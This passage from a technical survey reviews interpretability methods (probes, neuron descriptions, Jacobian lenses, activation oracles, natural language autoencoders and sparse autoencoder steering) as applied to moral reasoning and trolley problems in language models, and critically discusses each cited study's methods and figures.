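A trolley case is more naturally a conflict between two ethical theories, utilitarianism and deontology. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a probe for each of five approaches to ethics: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They used six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters and scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark with a separate set of questions for each approach.

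The probes were logistic and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer "A" or "B". In Llama 3.3 70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarian probe 84%. Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other ethical approaches. The deontology probe scored 67% on the virtue questions, but the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, about chance. The researchers take this unevenness as evidence that the models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from bad to good.

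These labels are closer to a verdict than those of Reblitz-Richardson, but they are still the benchmark's answers rather than the model's. In the utilitarian set, the label is the letter of the more pleasant scenario. If the model usually answers correctly, a probe could score well just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

Xu and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the deontological and utilitarian probes disagreed. If *p*_d and *p*_u are the two probes' probabilities, their conflict score is

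*C* = |*p*_d − *p*_u| × min(*c*_d, *c*_u), with *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|.

The quantity *c* measures a probe's confidence, which rises from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 differ by 0.8 and both have a confidence of 0.8, so *C* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 differ by 0.5, but the second has a confidence of only 0.2, so *C* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

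To test whether internal conflict goes with unstable answers, the researchers took prompts with high and low conflict scores and had three models answer each prompt ten times. They measured instability by the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits when all ten agree, 0.47 bits when they split nine to one and 1 bit when they split evenly.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation between conflict and entropy |
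|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.362 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.317 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but conflict accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. The share is probably lower for prompts in general, because Xu and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores. For Mistral and Llama, they discarded more than two-thirds of the 200 selected scenarios because they couldn't extract valid choices. They also did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios, which they note might cause both the disagreement and the unstable answers.

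It is also unclear what a difference between the two probes' outputs means. The utilitarian probe learned to predict which of two scenarios is more pleasant, while the deontological probe learned from prompts that combine a scenario with an excuse and a question about whether the scenario should occur. When both probes run on the same prompt, at least one of them was not trained on that format. If one gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the format mismatch may explain the gap even if there is no conflict between duties and consequences.

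Checks after the paper's submission gave reason to doubt the probes. Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning and found only a low correlation between a probe's predictions on the original and reworded versions. They conclude that the probes partly respond to surface features of the benchmark's templates. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states also changed how often a model chose A or B without making its ethical answers more accurate, which is consistent with the probes having picked up something about the answer format.

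Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer between approaches as a solid finding because, they argue, probes relying on surface cues would transfer equally well between all approaches. But each approach had its own prompt template. The commonsense prompts ask whether something is morally acceptable, for instance, while the virtue prompts ask whether a behavior reflects a trait. Some templates resemble each other more than others do, so a probe that relied only on the templates could also transfer unevenly. To rule this out, researchers would need to use the same question format for every approach and train the probes on several wordings.

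### Probes at successive reasoning steps

When a model reasons in writing, the considerations it draws on may change before it reaches a verdict. To study this, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through everyday moral scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and give a judgment. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each written step.

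The labels came from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which read each step and divided 100 points among five ethical theories. Three of these were utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The other two base morality on agreement: contractualism asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism asks which rules self-interested people would accept. A linear probe then tried to predict the mixture from the hidden state. The researchers measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

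*D* = Σₖ *y*ₖ log(*y*ₖ/*ŷ*ₖ),

where *y*ₖ is the share of points that theory *k* received and *ŷ*ₖ is the probe's prediction. A perfect prediction gives an error of 0. The probes trained on 350 scenarios per model, with 75 more for choosing when to stop and 75 for the final test.

The probes' lowest error was 0.123 for Llama, at layer 63 of 81, and 0.137 for Qwen, at layer 17. A baseline that used only the typical mixture for each step had errors of 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen, and an even split between the five theories had errors of 0.199 and 0.189. For Llama, knowing the step number reduced the error by 0.040, and using the hidden state reduced it by another 0.036. The probes did learn something about individual scenarios, but about half of their advantage over an even split was available without using the hidden states.

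In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers had errors within 0.005 of the lowest, as did 14 layers in Qwen, so the best layers are not locations where the models store ethical theories. The probes failed in 23 of Qwen's late layers, where errors rose above 1 from layer 57 onward and reached 11.77 at layer 78, far worse than guessing an even split. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and exclude those layers from their claims, so the study does not show whether Qwen's late layers contain the information.

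The errors also varied by step:

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, error | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Llama, main theory correct | 43% | 48% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen, error | 0.094 | 0.171 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| Qwen, main theory correct | 43% | 43% | 55% | 67% |

Utilitarianism was the leading theory at step 3 in both models. Llama's error was also lowest at that step, so Huang and colleagues suggest that it represents the theories most clearly when its reasoning turns utilitarian. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern. Its error was lowest at step 1, which was also one of the two steps where its probe was worst at identifying the leading theory. This is probably because a nearly even mixture of theories is easy to approximate but has no clear leader.

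Most of the mixtures were fairly even. The leading theory received a median of 35 points out of 100, and more than 50 in only 8.1% of steps. This evenness weakens the check on the labels, which compared human annotators' mixtures with the scoring model's. The average cosine similarity was 0.859, but an annotator who split the points evenly, without distinguishing the theories at all, would get 0.894 against a mixture of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

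The probes may also have learned the vocabulary of the theories. Each hidden state came from the end of a passage the model had just written, and the scoring model labeled that same passage. If the passage mentions rights and duties, the hidden state will probably carry traces of those words, and the scoring model will probably award points to deontology. A classifier that uses only the words of each step would be a stronger baseline than the average mixture. The probes also did not transfer between models. A probe trained on Llama and tested on Qwen, or the reverse, had an error of 0.182, which is worse than the baseline that uses only the step number.

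These labels describe the reasons in the text but not the verdict. Two models could use the same mix of reasons based on duty and consequences and still disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge.

Training a probe on the verdict itself during written reasoning is difficult because the text often names possible answers along the way. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether probes detect the model's eventual answer or just the option it is about to mention. In two model families, the probes recovered the upcoming mention far more accurately than the final answer. With a different model and task, they mainly detected the final answer, so researchers have to check this in each new setting. On a trolley prompt, a hidden state just before the words "pulling the lever would save five" might look like a decision to pull it, even if the model later rejects the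 idea.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* offers a way around this by labeling hidden states by their effects. The researchers copied each state from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, and labeled the state by whether the copy led the model to the right answer. Trolley cases have no agreed right answer, so the label could instead be whether the copy changes the model's verdict. Such labels would train a probe to detect hidden states that can affect the verdict, not just those that come before a telling word.

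## Describing in words what is active on a trolley prompt

A probe can find only what researchers train it to find, so it will miss any concept that a network uses on trolley cases but nobody thought to label. Other methods start from the network's activity and describe it in ordinary language. They may describe single neurons, list the words that a hidden state is likely to lead to, or have a second language model write about the hidden state. So far, researchers have substantially tested only neuron descriptions on trolley prompts.

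### How Transluce describes a neuron

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, but people still wrote better ones. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce improved the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) and used it on all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

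For each neuron, the researchers searched a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages for the excerpts that activated it most. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so each neuron has two sets of excerpts and two descriptions. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

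A language model then read 10 to 20 of the excerpts, with the most active words marked, and proposed a description. It did this 25 times per neuron. To choose among the candidates, Choi and colleagues used another model, called a simulator, to predict the neuron's activation at every token of some new excerpts. The simulator was given one candidate description at a time, and each candidate's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The new excerpts included five random ones, which lowered the scores of descriptions broad enough to fit almost any text. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while a candidate listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

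On a test of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a simulator that wasn't trained for the task, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variance in a neuron's activations unexplained. The excerpts come mostly from the top of each neuron's range, so a description may not fit its weaker activity. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. *NeuronScope* (2026) objects to giving each neuron a single description, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things then gets a vague generalization.

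### Fifty-four moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce's descriptions to audit Llama 3.1 8B in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (latest version October 2026). Of their 54 prompts, 31 are trolley cases with five people on one track and one on the other. Fifteen of these change how the agent diverts the trolley, for example with a crowbar, a bribe or a software command. The other 16 keep the lever and change the people, for example by making the one person the user's sibling or the five convicted criminals. The remaining 23 prompts are six role-playing scenarios and a mixed set of 17 that includes the standard lever and footbridge cases, policy questions and questions about ethical theory.

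The model replied to each prompt, and Transluce's interface listed the neurons whose activation had been extreme at some token of the prompt or the reply. It ranked them by the score

*s* = *a*/*q*,

where *a* is the neuron's activation and *q* is a level that this neuron exceeds on only about one token in 100,000. (For strongly negative activations, *q* is an equally rare low level.) After removing negative scores, Dasdan and colleagues typically had between 21,000 and 50,000 neurons per prompt.

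They called a neuron ethics-labeled if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm", "safety" or "dilemma". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used these words in an unrelated sense. In each of the four sets of prompts, ethics-labeled neurons made up on average between 5.1% and 5.7% of the listed neurons. On a typical trolley prompt, that is more than 2,000 neurons. The study included no non-moral prompts, such as recipes, so it is unclear whether moral content raises this share.

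The ranking differed more between the sets. The highest-ranked ethics-labeled neuron had a median position of 3 in both trolley sets and 9 in the other two. In the trolley sets, about two of the top ten neurons were ethics-labeled, roughly four times the share in the whole list.

Moral vocabulary in the prompt does not explain this pattern well. A prompt asking the model to rank five moral foundations was full of moral terms, but the first ethics-labeled neuron was in position 78. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that the pattern depends on a concrete choice about harm to particular people. That would fit the lever and footbridge cases (positions 4 and 3) and a dilemma about an overcrowded lifeboat (position 5), but not a question about the United States' role in world affairs, where the first ethics-labeled neuron was in position 2.

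The moral vocabulary may also have come from the model's reply. Each neuron's score can come from any token of the prompt or the reply, and the exported data do not show which. Replies to trolley prompts often discuss utilitarianism and the greater good, so an ethics-labeled neuron could rank highly because of the reply rather than the prompt. Researchers would have to score the prompt's tokens separately to find out.

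### A neuron for dilemmas

Much of the trolley result depends on one neuron, number 3837 in layer 16 (layers run from 0 to 31). According to its description, it responds to "ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism, and action choices related to saving people", among other things. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley variants and for the standard lever and footbridge cases. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethics-labeled, the median rank of the first ethics-labeled neuron went from 3 to 6 in one trolley set and to 7 in the other. The share of ethics-labeled neurons in the top ten fell from four times their overall share to about twice that share.

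This is the closest thing in the study to a dilemma detector, but Dasdan and colleagues report its rank only on prompts that contain both a trolley and a dilemma, so their data do not show which one it responds to. Its description does not settle the question either, because the excerpts it was based on may have included trolley problems. Researchers could test it with the floodwater prompt and the prompt in which the five people are already dead, which separate dilemmas from trolley stories.

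The neuron's presence in the top ten also cannot indicate the model's verdict, because the neuron was there on every trolley variant and the verdicts varied. Its exact level of activity might still be related to the verdict, but that would need a separate test.

### Rail transport and lever words

Transluce's interface also groups neurons with similar descriptions and gives each group a title. On the lever prompt in the set that varies the mechanism, the largest group was about rail transport, with 137 neurons. Science and medicine came next with 133, followed by mathematics with 92, and chemistry and sports with 89 each. The largest group with an ethics-related title ranked twelfth.

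The groups appear in order of size, and the interface exports no measure of how active each group is, so the order doesn't show that the model treats the lever case mainly as a problem about railways. Many of the large groups also have nothing to do with the prompt. A large medical group may only mean that many of the model's neurons have medical descriptions.

The order is not stable either. The mixed set contains the same lever prompt with different spacing. For that version, the medical group came first with 172 neurons and rail transport came second with 113. Six of the ten highest-scoring neurons were the same for both prompts. Each prompt had only one reply for each kind of list, so random variation between replies may explain the differences.

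The rankings of individual neurons also partly follow the words in the prompt. To examine this, Dasdan and colleagues set aside the ethics-labeled neurons and listed the five highest-scoring remaining neurons for each prompt. The table shows how many prompts had each neuron in that top five.

| Description of neuron | Layer | Mechanism varies (15 prompts) | People vary (16 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
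| The letter patterns "Bar re" and "Bar ra" | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Particular named entities or brands | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Pulling a lever or trigger | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| "Routing" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "Junction" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Override" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lever neuron reached the top five mainly in the set where every prompt contains a lever. In the other set, it did so only for the standard lever prompt. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.037, but Dasdan and colleagues chose this neuron after looking at the lists, which makes a value this low more likely to arise by chance.

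Even a reliable difference might reflect only the word "lever". The "lever" description includes the phrase "if you pull this lever", which could as easily come from a machine manual as from a moral dilemma. Researchers could separate the word from its role in the dilemma by comparing a trolley prompt that calls the lever a "handle" with an ordinary text about operating a lever. The neurons for "routing", "junction" and "override" are even more likely to be word detectors, since they are in the first layer.

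The prompts' wording could also explain the results of a broader comparison. Dasdan and colleagues took the eight highest-scoring neurons of any kind for each prompt and measured how far their ranks had moved from those on the standard lever prompt, giving more weight to neurons with higher scores. The average distance was 232.6 when the people changed and 261.9 when the mechanism changed. The nearest prompt made the one person the user's sibling (108.3), and the farthest used a hypnotic trigger instead of the agent's own hand on the lever (423.3). Changing the mechanism replaces words such as "lever", so we would expect a larger distance if the top neurons depend on the prompt's vocabulary. However, some new mechanisms also add morally relevant facts, such as deception or bribery, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of these facts from the effect of the wording.

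### Nineteen verdicts to intervene

Dasdan and colleagues also coded the model's verdict in each of the 31 trolley replies. Nineteen recommended diverting the trolley, one recommended doing nothing, and eleven made no definite recommendation. The model recommended diverting in 11 of the 15 prompts that varied the mechanism, but in only 8 of the 16 that varied the people. It recommended doing nothing when diverting the trolley would save five wealthy people and kill a homeless person. When the wealthy and the homeless were swapped, it recommended diverting.

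For the standard lever prompt, the model generated the utilitarian argument and then a statement that the choice depends on one's moral perspective, but it gave a confidence rating of 8 out of 10. A researcher who treated that rating as confidence in the conventional answer would be attributing to the model a verdict that its response did not contain.

The verdicts and the neuron lists come from different replies, so neither can explain the other. Dasdan and colleagues collected the text for coding in one session and the neuron scores in another, and the model may not have reached the same verdict both times. They collected only one reply per prompt in each session, so they could not check how often the verdict changes.

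The study is also observational, recording the neurons' activity without changing it, so a high score does not show that a neuron affects the verdict. The score compares a neuron's activation with its usual range, but the neuron's effect also depends on the vector it adds to the hidden state and on what later layers do with that vector. An unusually active neuron can add a vector that has no bearing on "yes" or "no". Neurons about numbers, death or medicine could also account for most of a moral judgment without any ethical term in their descriptions. Dasdan and colleagues make this last point themselves, and propose switching off or altering candidate neurons to see whether the verdict changes.

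### The words a hidden state leads to

A lens converts a whole hidden state into a ranked list of words. The simplest kind is the logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). It applies the model's last step to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concept along a different direction, and the logit lens then gives the wrong words. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

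The Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each number of one hidden state on each number of a later one. For a layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

**J**_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final(*t*′) / ∂**h**_ℓ(*t*),

where **h**_ℓ(*t*) is the hidden state of token *t* after layer ℓ, and **h**_final(*t*′) is the final hidden state of the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 varied texts, so it reflects what a hidden state tends to make the model write in general, not just in one prompt. The lens multiplies a hidden state by **J**_ℓ and then applies the model's last step. The logit lens is the special case in which **J**_ℓ changes nothing.

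Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "rail" and (0, 1) for "kill". A middle layer has the hidden state (2, 1), and the later layers swap the two numbers on average. The logit lens gives "rail" a score of 2 and "kill" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), so it ranks "kill" above "rail".

The Jacobian lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary, without labeled examples. Changing the hidden states along these directions also changes what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens output just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with an equal amount of "Rugby", and Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers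 in 88% of trials.

The lens can also reveal steps that the model does not write down. Claude was instructed to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

A word's absence from the lens does not mean that the model lacks the concept. In another experiment, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when Claude was asked when the events took place. Likewise, a model could use the distinction between a side effect and a means in a trolley case without "means" appearing. A word could also appear without the model using the concept, because mentioning a concept in a prompt can bring it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it.

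Each direction in the original lens stands for one token, so the lens cannot return phrases such as "double effect". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a version for longer expressions. The lens gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word of the output.

Researchers can also use the lens as a detector by choosing a list of words and adding up the probabilities the lens assigns to those words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well these totals predict the behavior of a model built for studying whether models recognize a test without saying so. To use the lens this way on a trolley prompt, researchers would again have to choose the concept beforehand.

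### Language models that read hidden states

A second language model can describe a hidden state in whole sentences rather than a list of words. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA, which trains a model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems unlike those in training.

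An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rule for inserting a hidden state **h** at the placeholder early in the network:

**r**′ = **r** + ‖**r**‖ **h**/‖**h**‖,

where **r** is the oracle's own hidden state at that token. The rule rescales **h** to the length of **r** before adding it, so that it is neither too weak to matter nor strong enough to swamp everything else. The oracle then writes an answer as usual. It learns from questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model received or which words come before and after the hidden state.

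In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle on a model trained to give hints about the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word. Training the oracle on more varied data consistently improved its results.

An oracle still needs a question, so the researcher partly chooses the concept. A natural language autoencoder, a method from 2026, needs none. It consists of two language models trained together. One turns a hidden state **h** into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the squared error

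‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²,

where **ĥ** is the rebuilt hidden state. A description that leaves out something important should make the rebuilt version less accurate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training was unstable unless both models were first trained on Claude's summaries of the text before each hidden state. The descriptions may therefore tend to summarize the text. The training objective also gives little weight to anything that makes up a small part of the hidden state. If a verdict accounts for 1% of the hidden state's variance, a description that omits it could still be enough to reconstruct the other 99%.

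Researchers have also tested these autoencoders with secret-word games. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used autoencoders trained on four original models to describe hidden states from twelve fine-tuned copies, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions, so a researcher who looked at only one position would usually have missed it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models tested.

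Decoders also make their own errors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "concept-specific blind spots", distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a hidden state and whether an oracle can put it into words. Descriptions can also contain invented details, which *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) addresses.

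Text inversion is a more serious problem for trolley cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a decoder may reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that text alone. Suppose an oracle receives the last hidden state of a lever prompt and answers that the model will pull the lever. Because the oracle is itself a language model, it could recover the words "trolley" and "lever", identify the trolley problem and give the usual answer, even if the hidden state contained no verdict.

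### Trying a decoder on a trolley prompt

No published study appears to have used a lens, an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder on a trolley prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It used the Jacobian lens to separate moral statements from other normative statements, with scores of 95% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing.

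Researchers could use the Jacobian lens to help distinguish recall from computation on a trolley case. The floodwater prompt contains no trolley, so if "trolley" or "philosophy" ranked highly in the middle layers, the model would probably have recognized the famous puzzle behind the new story. Researchers could then remove the directions for those words and see whether the verdict changed. If "trolley" did not appear, that would be weaker evidence that the model had not recognized the puzzle, since a model can use a concept that the lens does not show.

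An autoencoder's description might include a consideration that nobody had thought to probe for. For a footbridge prompt, for example, it might mention doubt about whether one body could stop a trolley. Researchers could treat that as a hypothesis and test it with a minimal pair of prompts, only one of which guarantees that pushing will work.

An oracle could answer a question about the verdict before the model has written anything. To rule out text inversion, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model to give opposite verdicts in the lever case, then take hidden states from both on the same prompt. An oracle that only reconstructs the text would give the same answer for both copies. If it reported the opposite verdicts correctly, it would have to be using other information in the hidden states. That information might still be only the upcoming word "yes" or "no", so half the prompts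 should ask whether to leave the lever alone, so that the same verdict is "yes" in one half and "no" in the other.

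## Sparse autoencoder features for moral content

Because single neurons are polysemantic, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a hidden state into more specific parts, called features. This could reveal a feature for dilemmas even if nobody had looked for one, and researchers could then strengthen or remove it. Public catalogues contain features with labels such as "ethical dilemmas", and researchers have used other features to shift models' answers to moral questionnaires. However, nobody seems to have published a causal test of such a feature on the lever or footbridge case.

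### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes a hidden state **h** from one layer and computes an activation for every feature:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ·**h** + *b*ᵢ),

where training sets the vector **e**ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ. This step is called encoding. Each feature also has a direction **d**ᵢ, and the decoding step rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of these directions:

**ĥ** = **c** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ,

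where **c** is a fixed vector that training also sets.

A model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state might get an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. If all of them could be active at once, there would be countless ways to rebuild each hidden state, and single features would mean little. Training therefore has to keep most features at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with a penalty, by minimizing the average of

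‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activation, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Other autoencoders use a fixed limit instead, such as keeping the 64 largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

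Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. Up to 35% was therefore missing, and this could include the model's verdict on a trolley problem, as with natural language autoencoders.

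The features come without names, so researchers label them from the texts that activate them most, much as Transluce labeled neurons. One of Templeton and colleagues' features responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. For this and three other features, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations per feature fitted the label. The strongest activations fitted well and the weaker ones less so. The transit feature, for instance, was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when its topic comes up, so a "dilemma" feature that is inactive on a trolley prompt would be weak evidence that the model has failed to detect the dilemma.

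### Three features, one feature or none

Suppose a lever prompt gives the hidden state (1, 1, 1), whose numbers stand for trolleys, dilemmas and one life against five, in that order. An autoencoder could encode this state in several ways, depending on which features it has learned. All feature directions below have length 1.

| Learned features | Active on the lever prompt | Squared error | Sum of activations |
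|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate features | Trolley 1, dilemma 1, one against five 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One combined feature, (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | Trolley problem 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| None in these directions | Nothing | 3 | 0 |

The combined feature rebuilds the hidden state as well as the three separate ones and incurs a smaller penalty, so training will favor it if the three concepts nearly always occur together. But a tram timetable involves only the trolley direction, and the floodwater prompt involves only the other two, so varied text favors separate features. A small autoencoder trained on text with few trolley problems may learn none of these features.

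A large autoencoder may learn both a "dilemma" feature and a combined "trolley problem" feature. On the lever prompt, the combined feature represents both concepts with a lower sparsity penalty than two active features would, so the "dilemma" feature can stay at zero even though it is active on other dilemmas. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite this effect, called feature absorption, as one reason labels can be incomplete. They also cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that no basic set of features stays the same as the autoencoder grows. The number of features a trolley problem has may therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model.

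### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of moral features so far. It covers seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, for a total of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first computed a vector for each of five moral foundations (those in Reblitz-Richardson's study except liberty) without using an autoencoder. For each foundation, they had about 200 one-sentence scenes of someone violating it, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote most of the scenes, and human experts reviewed them. The control scenes had the same format but showed breaches of social convention that aren't moral violations. Each foundation's vector **v** is the difference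 of means between its scenes and the control scenes at the last token, scaled to length 1. These controls are better than ordinary neutral text because they should also remove whatever all rule-breaking has in common.

Yu and colleagues then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher along its vector than the comparison posts. The overlap was large, though Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". In the median base model, a random post about authority outscored a random comparison post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%. These figures come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen from layers where the difference in scores had the expected sign. The difference had the wrong sign in an average of 33% of layers in the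 base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

Public autoencoders were available for only four of the 14 models. For every fourth layer or so, Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and each foundation's vector,

*r*ᵢ = **d**ᵢ·**v** / (‖**d**ᵢ‖‖**v**‖),

and kept the ten features with the highest values. To label these, they searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe them and assign a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Five people who knew moral foundations theory checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

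Some of the resulting features are clearly relevant to harm, such as one in the instruction-tuned Llama for descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity. Others have little to do with morality. One authority feature is for mentions of assistants and their job titles, and a sanctity feature has a sample text about drug metabolism. The paper's text describes one feature in layer 19 as a care feature for emotional distress, but the table lists it as an authority feature for organizational management. None of the features in the four published lists is about trolleys or dilemmas.

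### Steering with vectors and with features

To test whether these directions affect a model's answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state of the last token before the answer. They scaled each direction to a fraction ρ of the layer's average hidden-state length, with ρ ranging from −0.20 to 0.20. The models answered a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. A model's score for each foundation is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to the five options.

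With the foundation vectors, the score for the matching foundation changed roughly in proportion to ρ in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, but the size of the change varied a lot between models. The paper reports slopes, apparently averaged over the five foundations, of 1.42 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.41 for its base version. At the strongest setting, ρ = 0.20, these correspond to shifts of about 0.28 and 0.08 points on the five-point scale. For Mistral 7B, the shifts would be 0.52 points after instruction tuning and 0.03 before. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the base versions were two to four times as responsive as the tuned ones.

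The researchers also used the selected features to steer the four models that had autoencoders. For each foundation, they added up the ten feature directions and scaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation, steering with this sum had a larger effect than steering with the foundation vector at the same relative strength. For example, the authority features changed the instruction-tuned Llama's answers, which the authority vector hardly affected.

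Yu and colleagues measured how much steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Within the main range of strengths, the vectors lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested, and by less than one point in nine of them. At twice that strength, one model's score fell by 5.2 points. The features lowered scores by at most about 1.3 points in three of the four models, but by 3.45 points in the instruction-tuned Llama, compared with 0.6 for its vector. (This comparison isn't exact, because the model's score without steering differed between the two tests, 65.2% and 62.9%.) In that model, the features may have a stronger effect on moral answers at least partly because they disturb the model more overall.

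The effects are also likely somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer with the largest effect and to report that effect. A direction unrelated to care could raise the care score by making the model pick higher ratings in general. Scores for the other four foundations under the same steering would help rule this out.

A second test partly addresses that worry. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care, and scored a different values questionnaire in a way that removes a general tendency to give high or low ratings. The steering should raise scores for values such as benevolence and lower them for values such as conformity. Scores moved as predicted in 76% of 84 cases, although these cases overlap because some scores are averages of others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four of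 the 14 models.

Neither questionnaire measures verdicts on specific cases. Strengthening a feature for care might make a model rate compassion more highly, but we couldn't infer from this what it would do in the lever case. Someone dies whichever option it chooses, so the feature could push it towards saving the five or towards sparing the one.

### Labels that don't describe the effect

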